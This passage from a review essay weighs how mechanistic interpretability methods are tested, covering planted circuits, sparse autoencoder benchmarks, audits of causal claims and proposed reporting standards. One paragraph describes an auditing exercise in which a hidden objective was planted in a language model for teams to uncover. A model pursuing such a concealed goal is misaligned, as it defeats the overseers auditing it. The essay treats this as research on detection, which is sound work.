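Defenders of autoencoders usually reply that these tests use them for the wrong task. To train a probe for harmful intent, a researcher has to think of harmful intent and collect examples of it. An autoencoder can be trained without doing either. Wu and colleagues accept this difference and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. The experience of Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also supports the reply, since its autoencoders helped most when the researchers didn't yet know what they were looking for.

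I would not expect a smoke alarm to lose credit because a thermometer measures temperature better, and the reply is right to that extent.

But the reply is also a claim about usefulness, and it needs a test too. A researcher who browses a large dictionary will always find something interesting, so the test should be whether browsing turns up more important facts than spending the same time reading the training data or talking to the model.

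Planting a secret in a model is a good way to test whether interpretability methods are improving, because the people who planted it know what there is to find. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 search for a hidden objective, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran.

The successful teams could also search the training data, including its suspicious documents, so it is hard to tell how much interpretability tools contributed. Semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was a strong baseline. A company auditing its own model has the training data and should search it. But the exercise is much stronger evidence that investigators can uncover a planted objective than that they need interpretability to do it.

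Separating the two would require comparing teams with equal time and access to the data, where only some teams had the internal tools. This is expensive with people but much easier with AI agents, which can repeat an investigation many times. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' comparison was closer to this design, and agents that could read descriptions of a model's activations did better than the baselines. This result somewhat supports the reply, although the agents used a newer method rather than sparse autoencoders.

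### High scores for the wrong mechanism

A smaller planted circuit allows a more exact check of the methods. Mueller and colleagues trained a network to do the name task with a circuit they had specified, so they knew which connections belonged to it. They measured the chance that each method would rank a connection in the circuit above one outside it. The table shows these results alongside the same methods' distances on the name task in GPT-2 small.

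| Method | Distance in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Recovery of the planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every connection in turn | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching with another prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Refined attribution patching, best version | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Patching every connection in turn gave the best match to GPT-2's behaviour, but it was worse than a random ranking at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues point out that the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and that testing each connection alone can mislead when connections work together. Attribution patching with average activations did poorly in GPT-2, where the benchmark patches in activations from another prompt and so favours methods that do the same. But it recovered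 the planted circuit slightly better than the version that uses activations from another prompt.

The two columns come from different networks, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that researchers can't infer a method's rank in one column from its rank in the other, and they have only the first column for GPT-2.

Chanin ran a similar check on autoencoders, using artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. The 35 trained autoencoders had room for about a quarter of these. Chanin also built a perfect autoencoder by hand, with the correct directions and activations. On spurious correlation removal, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. With 500 latents switched off, the measure tended to rank better autoencoders lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between the scores and true quality.

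Sparse probing did much better, but it stopped being informative too early, because an autoencoder can score almost perfectly while many of its directions are noticeably wrong. When classifiers could use 16 latents, they detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every autoencoder. Yet the average similarity between an autoencoder's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

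A weakness of planted answers is that someone has to choose what to plant. Chanin's artificial activations are sums of a few directions because many researchers think language models work that way. If that view is wrong, an autoencoder could recover every planted direction and still misdescribe a real model. The planted circuit has the same limitation, since nobody knows whether circuits that arise on their own resemble ones that researchers design.

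Practical tests avoid this problem, but they test the mechanism even less directly. A steering vector that makes a model write about baseball is useful even if it works through a route the model never normally uses, as Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction did. Conversely, the account of how a small network adds numbers with dials is among the best explanations in the field, but it would do poorly on any practical test.

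## What papers disclose, how they are reviewed and which rules are proposed

Interpretability researchers already know many good checks. They can run a method on a randomised network, retrain an autoencoder from another seed, or plant a circuit and see whether the method finds it. But few researchers are required to run these checks, and readers often can't tell whether anyone ran them. Whether they can tell depends on where the work appeared and what the researchers chose to disclose.

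### Conferences, company pages and forums

Some mechanistic interpretability research goes through peer review at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Much of the rest appears on company research pages, such as Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, or on forums such as LessWrong. In their survey, Barez and colleagues print citations to formally published work in orange and all others in green. They warn that green doesn't mean unreliable, because leading organisations may have reviewed some of this work thoroughly themselves. Outsiders can't see those internal reviews, though, so they can't check how thorough they were.

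Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, collected 617 papers on explaining machine-learning models from these three conferences in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and it classed 19% of the papers, about 117, as mechanistic interpretability. The figure is rough, since the team's own answers matched the model's in only 22 of 25 spot checks, and it leaves out everything on company pages and forums.

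Of all 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method and only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The proportions may differ for mechanistic papers, but Lan and colleagues point out that checking somebody else's result takes time and brings little prestige, so researchers with a deadline write a new paper instead.

Conference review has the advantage that reviewers can demand another experiment before a paper comes out. But they normally judge the written paper without rerunning the work. Reviewers accepted both of the contradictory accounts of the card-shuffling networks.

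Forums are much faster. Within weeks of Goodfire's test of how many neurons a model needs, another group had repeated it on other models. But nobody has to answer a critic on a forum, and good criticism gets lost there. Lan and colleagues cite a researcher who retested the name circuit in GPT-2 small with a stricter method and found that it recovered only a fraction of the original effect. That result is in a LessWrong comment, so someone who reads only the original paper will see only the 87% figure.

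Researchers can use company web pages to describe models that nobody else can study, at whatever length they like. No outsider decides whether the evidence is good enough. Some companies label early results as such, as Anthropic did with its update on the Jacobian lens, but people who cite the post can easily leave that label out.

### An audit of causal claims

Reviewers could do more if papers stated what their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu hand-picked ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes, and looked for statements of the assumptions that make an experimental result evidence for a causal claim. One such assumption is that a patch didn't activate a pathway the network normally leaves unused.

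| What the audit looked for | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section stating the assumptions behind the causal claim | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A falsifiability test | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A clear line between validation scores and those assumptions | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The last row covers a habit that Lin and Liu call validation-metric substitution. A researcher treats a score, such as one showing that a circuit is highly faithful or that a latent has one clear meaning, as proof of the mechanism. Only two papers clearly avoided this, including Makelov and colleagues' study of misleading patches, and both set out to criticise such scores.

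The audit is decent evidence that the habit exists but poor evidence of how common it is, since it covered only ten papers and one person coded them all. Six of the papers did discuss some of their assumptions, though not in a separate section.

Lin and Liu's count of zero falsifiability tests also rests on a stricter standard than it seems to. They record none for Wang and colleagues' paper on the name circuit, but most people would count its completeness test, which the circuit failed, and its successful prediction of sentences that confuse the model.

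For a second audit, two people coded 30 papers using only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area. They found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of them, and Lin and Liu treat this as their most robust finding. But abstracts don't list a paper's sections, so the coders had almost no way to find one. The number of papers that substituted a validation score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the coders' disagreements.

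There were many disagreements. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, the coders gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.57 - 0.42}{1 - 0.42} \approx 0.26$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each coder had kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. When another person recoded the 30 papers, the kappa between the new answers and the settled ones was only 0.08 on this question.

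Lin and Liu argue that the disagreement strengthens their case because it shows how hard the assumptions are to find. But firm agreement that the papers disclosed nothing would also have supported their case, so the disagreement is weak evidence for it. Their better argument, which doesn't rely on the counts, is that every causal claim depends on assumptions, and readers can't judge the claim without knowing them.

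### A rule borrowed from econometrics

Economists who study cause and effect are used to stating such assumptions. Suppose people who took a training course later earn more than people who didn't. The difference measures the effect of the course only if the two groups would have earned the same without it, and if one person's training doesn't change another person's pay. Economists still argue about whether assumptions like these hold, but stating them makes it clear what the disagreement is about.

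Lin and Liu want interpretability papers to follow the same custom. The abstract would state whether the claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. The main text would number the assumptions and justify each one. The researchers would have to test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or state what finding would count against it. Finally, they would discuss what remains of the conclusion if the key assumptions fail.

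Applied to the claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small choose between two names, the rule would produce something like this:

| Assumption | A way to test it | What remains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit includes every route by which the model chooses the name | Remove the same heads from the circuit and the full model, and compare them | These heads contribute to the choice, but so do others |
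| Patching doesn't open a route that the model normally leaves unused | Patch the whole component as well as the chosen part of it | The patch can change the answer, but may not show how the model normally finds it |
| The gap between the two names' scores captures the behaviour | Repeat the experiment with another metric | The claim covers this one preference, under this one metric |

The test in the first row is the one the circuit failed, so under the rule the weaker claim in the right-hand column would have had to appear next to the stronger one. The second row is where the rule might have prevented a mistake, because its test is the one that exposed Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction. A researcher who had to write that assumption down would probably have thought of the test sooner. (Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues never dealt with this problem, which is unfair,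 because Makelov and colleagues only described it a year later.)

Researchers can comply with the rule by stating what would count against an assumption and then never looking for it. The rule also applies only to papers that use causal language, so a cautious author could avoid it by replacing "this circuit performs the task" with something vaguer. Lin and Liu try to prevent this by requiring researchers to state plainly in every abstract whether they claim a cause or just an association.

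### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

A list of assumptions doesn't set a standard for how good an explanation has to be. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose stricter requirements because they want to use interpretability to evaluate models. An explanation should be falsifiable, meaning that a test could prove it wrong, and reproducible, which for them includes holding up on unfamiliar inputs. It should also predict failures that nobody has seen yet.

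Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor". Suppose that a certain neuron causes this choice, and that in the training data all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. The neuron might detect doctors, in which case the model is choosing a gender by profession, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit every sentence that resembles the training data, so repeating the test on such sentences can't distinguish them. They lead to different predictions for a female doctor or a male nurse, so a researcher has to test those cases before changing the model.

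Each standard would have caught a different kind of mistake. Requiring falsifiability would have exposed the looseness that Daniel Tan complained about in the linear representation hypothesis. Testing on other data would have shown that the meaning of a neuron in BERT changed with the dataset. Requiring predictions would have exposed the mistaken idea that a model closes brackets by counting them.

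Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models reach their answers through concepts that experts chose beforehand. In one study of knee X-rays, doctors could improve the model's diagnosis by correcting a concept. "Attention" means treating the words a model attends to as the explanation of its answer.

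No family gets three yeses, which is probably fair. But the ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they leave out circuits, the field's most typical product. The "yes" for probes could also mislead, because a probe that does well every time may do just as well on a random network.

### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

Researchers can also commit to numerical thresholds in advance. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a transformer with about 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, wrote a complete specification of how it works, and set four thresholds for the specification to meet.

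| What McCann compared | Threshold | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the specification and the model | Average divergence below 0.0001 | The specification gives different answers |
| Their weights, once aligned | Largest squared difference below 0.001 | The specification describes a different network |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching each part | Correlation above 0.99 | The answers match but the route is wrong |
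| Predicted and measured effects of removing each part | Correlation above 0.99 | The specification is wrong about which parts matter |

Under this proposal, a claim that misses its threshold would count as failed, and the researcher couldn't quietly replace it with a weaker one. For example, if Wang and colleagues had set a threshold for their completeness test, the name circuit would have failed it, and people might remember the circuit less for its 87% score.

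McCann openly reports the following problems with the results, which show how little a pass can mean. The specification was an annotated copy of the trained weights, so it was bound to match them. The two correlations were also bound to be high, because the prediction method was mathematically equivalent to the measurement. Only the comparison of outputs was a real test within a single network, and the divergence was 1.74 times the limit.

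The changes of plan are more worrying. McCann had planned to predict the effects with attribution patching, but in three of the five networks its predictions tended to go in the wrong direction, and McCann replaced it with the method that couldn't fail. McCann had also planned to write the specification by hand but used the trained weights instead. Both changes had technical reasons, but a fixed threshold gives little protection when the researcher can change the measure it applies to.

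The thresholds were more useful when McCann compared networks trained from different seeds. Predictions based on one network correlated with measurements on the others at only 0.52 to 0.69, which was too low to pass. Under a looser standard, McCann could have called the networks broadly similar. Instead, the failure led to the paper's main finding, that the networks represent much the same things in coordinates that differ by a rotation.

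### Review that continues after publication

All these rules apply before a paper is published, but Lan and colleagues want review to continue afterwards. They propose a public platform where anyone could comment on a single graph, upload a failed replication or continue another person's unfinished experiment. Users would also debate guidelines, with links to the evidence, and good reviewers would build a public record that might help their careers.

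The platform would also record which claims depend on which. If an assumption were found to be false, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that relied on it. Such warnings could have helped when researchers found that retraining a sparse autoencoder produces different latents, because many earlier claims had treated latents as the network's own parts. The platform would also have shown the stricter test of the name circuit next to the original result, and it might have put the two teams studying card-shuffling networks in touch sooner.

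Lan and colleagues use an imaginary audit to show what a guideline could catch. In it, a study claims that certain parts of a model recognise heart attacks in short descriptions of patients. The prompts are sensible and the auditors can reproduce the graphs, but the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several of the parts have no effect or the opposite effect, so the claim does not hold.

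This can happen because the probability of each answer depends on the scores of all the answers. Suppose the model gives a score of 2 to each of the labels "urgent", "non-urgent" and "unclear", so each has a probability of 33%. A patch leaves "urgent" at 2, raises "non-urgent" to 2.5 and lowers "unclear" to −1. The probability of "urgent" rises to 37%, which looks like a success, but the probability of "non-urgent" rises to 61%, so the patch has made the model more likely to send the patient home.

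Other fields offer precedents for shared standards. MIAME, from 2001, sets out the minimum that biologists should report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, so that other people can interpret and repeat it. In medicine, GRADE is a system for rating how certain the evidence for a treatment is. These examples are less encouraging for the platform, because its use is voluntary, whereas a journal can reject a microarray paper that leaves out the required details. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no users yet.

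### Grading the explanation itself

Barez and colleagues define measurements for their five qualities of a good explanation. For example, they calculate a circuit's specificity to one behaviour by dividing the effect of removing the circuit on that behaviour by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and several others. If removing the circuit lowers performance by 3 points on the name task and by 1 point on each of two unrelated tasks, its specificity is 3/5, or 0.6. To measure whether an explanation helps people, researchers would ask them to predict the model's behaviour with and without it, then report the difference.

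In this procedure, the researcher first specifies the behaviour and the criteria for success, then chooses baselines such as random directions and single neurons. The researcher runs the method with several seeds and settings and reports all five results along with the failures. Rerunning with other seeds would have revealed the unstable latents early, and comparing latents with simple baselines would have shown early on that they are a poor way to steer a model.

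It would also be expensive, especially where it requires studies with people. Barez and colleagues add that other metrics could be reasonable too and that any pass mark would be partly arbitrary.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on the philosophy of science to set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. The explanation must be about the network itself, refer to things that really exist inside it, trace a chain of causes step by step, and be falsifiable. The paper also separates behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from explanatory faithfulness, where every intermediate step matches too. The 87% score for the name circuit measures behavioural faithfulness, though people easily mistake it for a measure of explanatory faithfulness. The second condition,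 that an explanation refer to things that really exist in the network, is hard to apply while researchers disagree about which parts of a network are real.

Several rival explanations might meet these conditions, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, list qualities for choosing between them. One is being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the log probability it gives the data minus its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. For example, adding an exception that makes the data 8 times as probable but takes 10 bits to state adds 3 bits to the score and subtracts 10, lowering it by 7. This criterion would count against Cammarata's idea that neurons spread from one meaning to related ones, unless somebody limits which meanings count as related.

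Another quality, co-explanation, bears directly on the complaint that the field is a pile of case studies. It measures how much an explanation gains by linking observations:

$$\text{co-explanation} = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{all the observations together})}{P(\text{first}) \times P(\text{second}) \times \dots}$$

Suppose one explanation gives each of two results a probability of 1/2 but implies that they always occur together. The probability of both is then 1/2, rather than the 1/4 it would be if they were independent, so the co-explanation is 1 bit. Separate explanations for each result would score 0. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that research on circuits does badly on this measure, because researchers study one circuit at a time and have few general principles about which circuits to expect. They compare cataloguing a model's features to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning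 how the beetles evolved.

This criterion covers something the other rules in this section miss, since a field could obey all of them and still produce only isolated findings. It is hard to use because nobody knows how to assign these probabilities to an informal account of a circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are most hopeful about turning explanations into proofs, as Wu and colleagues did for the card-shuffling networks. Jaburi was one of those colleagues, which may have affected the ratings, but the method did expose failures that the earlier tests had missed.

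### Would rules do more harm than good?

One objection is that checklists produce false rigour, because people learn to write the expected paragraph and reviewers stop thinking once every box is ticked. Lin and Liu themselves worry about boilerplate. Lan and colleagues answer that guidelines should be minimal and that passing them should be only one consideration among many. They are right, but their platform might also score the validity of claims automatically, and people could easily quote the score and skip the debate.

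The evidence supports the objection mainly for numbers. Three of McCann's four thresholds were impossible to fail within a single network. Two popular measures for sparse autoencoders could give an untrained autoencoder a better score than a trained one. In both cases, seeing only the result would have made a reader more confident than seeing no number at all. A written assumption is less likely to mislead in this way, because readers are more likely to ask whether it is true.

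The other objection is that the field is too young for rules. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the argument that researchers should discard many current methods as broken rather than build standards around them. They also discuss deep learning, where useful methods came long before any theory. They reply that deep learning's predictions kept improving on agreed benchmarks, while research on explanations has no such clear signal of progress.

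That reply is reasonable but leaves open which rules are safe to adopt now. If a conference had made reconstruction error the standard for sparse autoencoders in 2023, it would have rewarded years of work on a score that turned out to be a poor guide to usefulness. A disclosure rule would have remained much more useful, because researchers can state their assumptions, report how many prompts they tried and compare their result with a random network whether they study neurons, latents or weights.

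Exploratory work shouldn't have to follow even these rules, or researchers will share less of it. The standard should depend on what is claimed, not where the work is published. A blog post that announces a mechanism should meet the same standard as a conference paper, while one that reports an odd pattern only needs to be labeled as exploratory.

### What is already in use

Most of these proposals have not been put into practice. Lin and Liu's disclosure rule, published in May 2026, was a recommendation to NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar conferences. In June, Lan and colleagues were still planning surveys and workshops to find out whether there was demand for their platform. In November, Barez and colleagues called both that proposal and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria "largely conceptual". Their own framework is more concrete, but they present it as a starting point and don't apply all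 five of its tests to any one existing explanation. McCann has applied the four thresholds to McCann's own work.

The proposals also come from a fairly small group of researchers. Fazl Barez is an author of the survey, of the paper by Lee and colleagues, and of the one by Lan and colleagues, so the survey's citations of the other two aren't evidence that outsiders have adopted them.

The standards in use are all voluntary, and they are mostly tools. Several teams have entered the shared benchmark for circuits, and a few researchers have turned explanations of small networks into proofs. David Bau's laboratory runs ARBOR, an open project where researchers post questions and partial results about reasoning models, and Second Look Research was set up to publish replications.

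Regulators aren't pushing for more. Lan and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but doesn't specify how. A developer could try to comply without mechanistic evidence. That leaves the conferences, which already make researchers fill in a checklist when they submit a paper and could easily add Lin and Liu's questions. But they can't impose a checklist on what a company posts on its own website.
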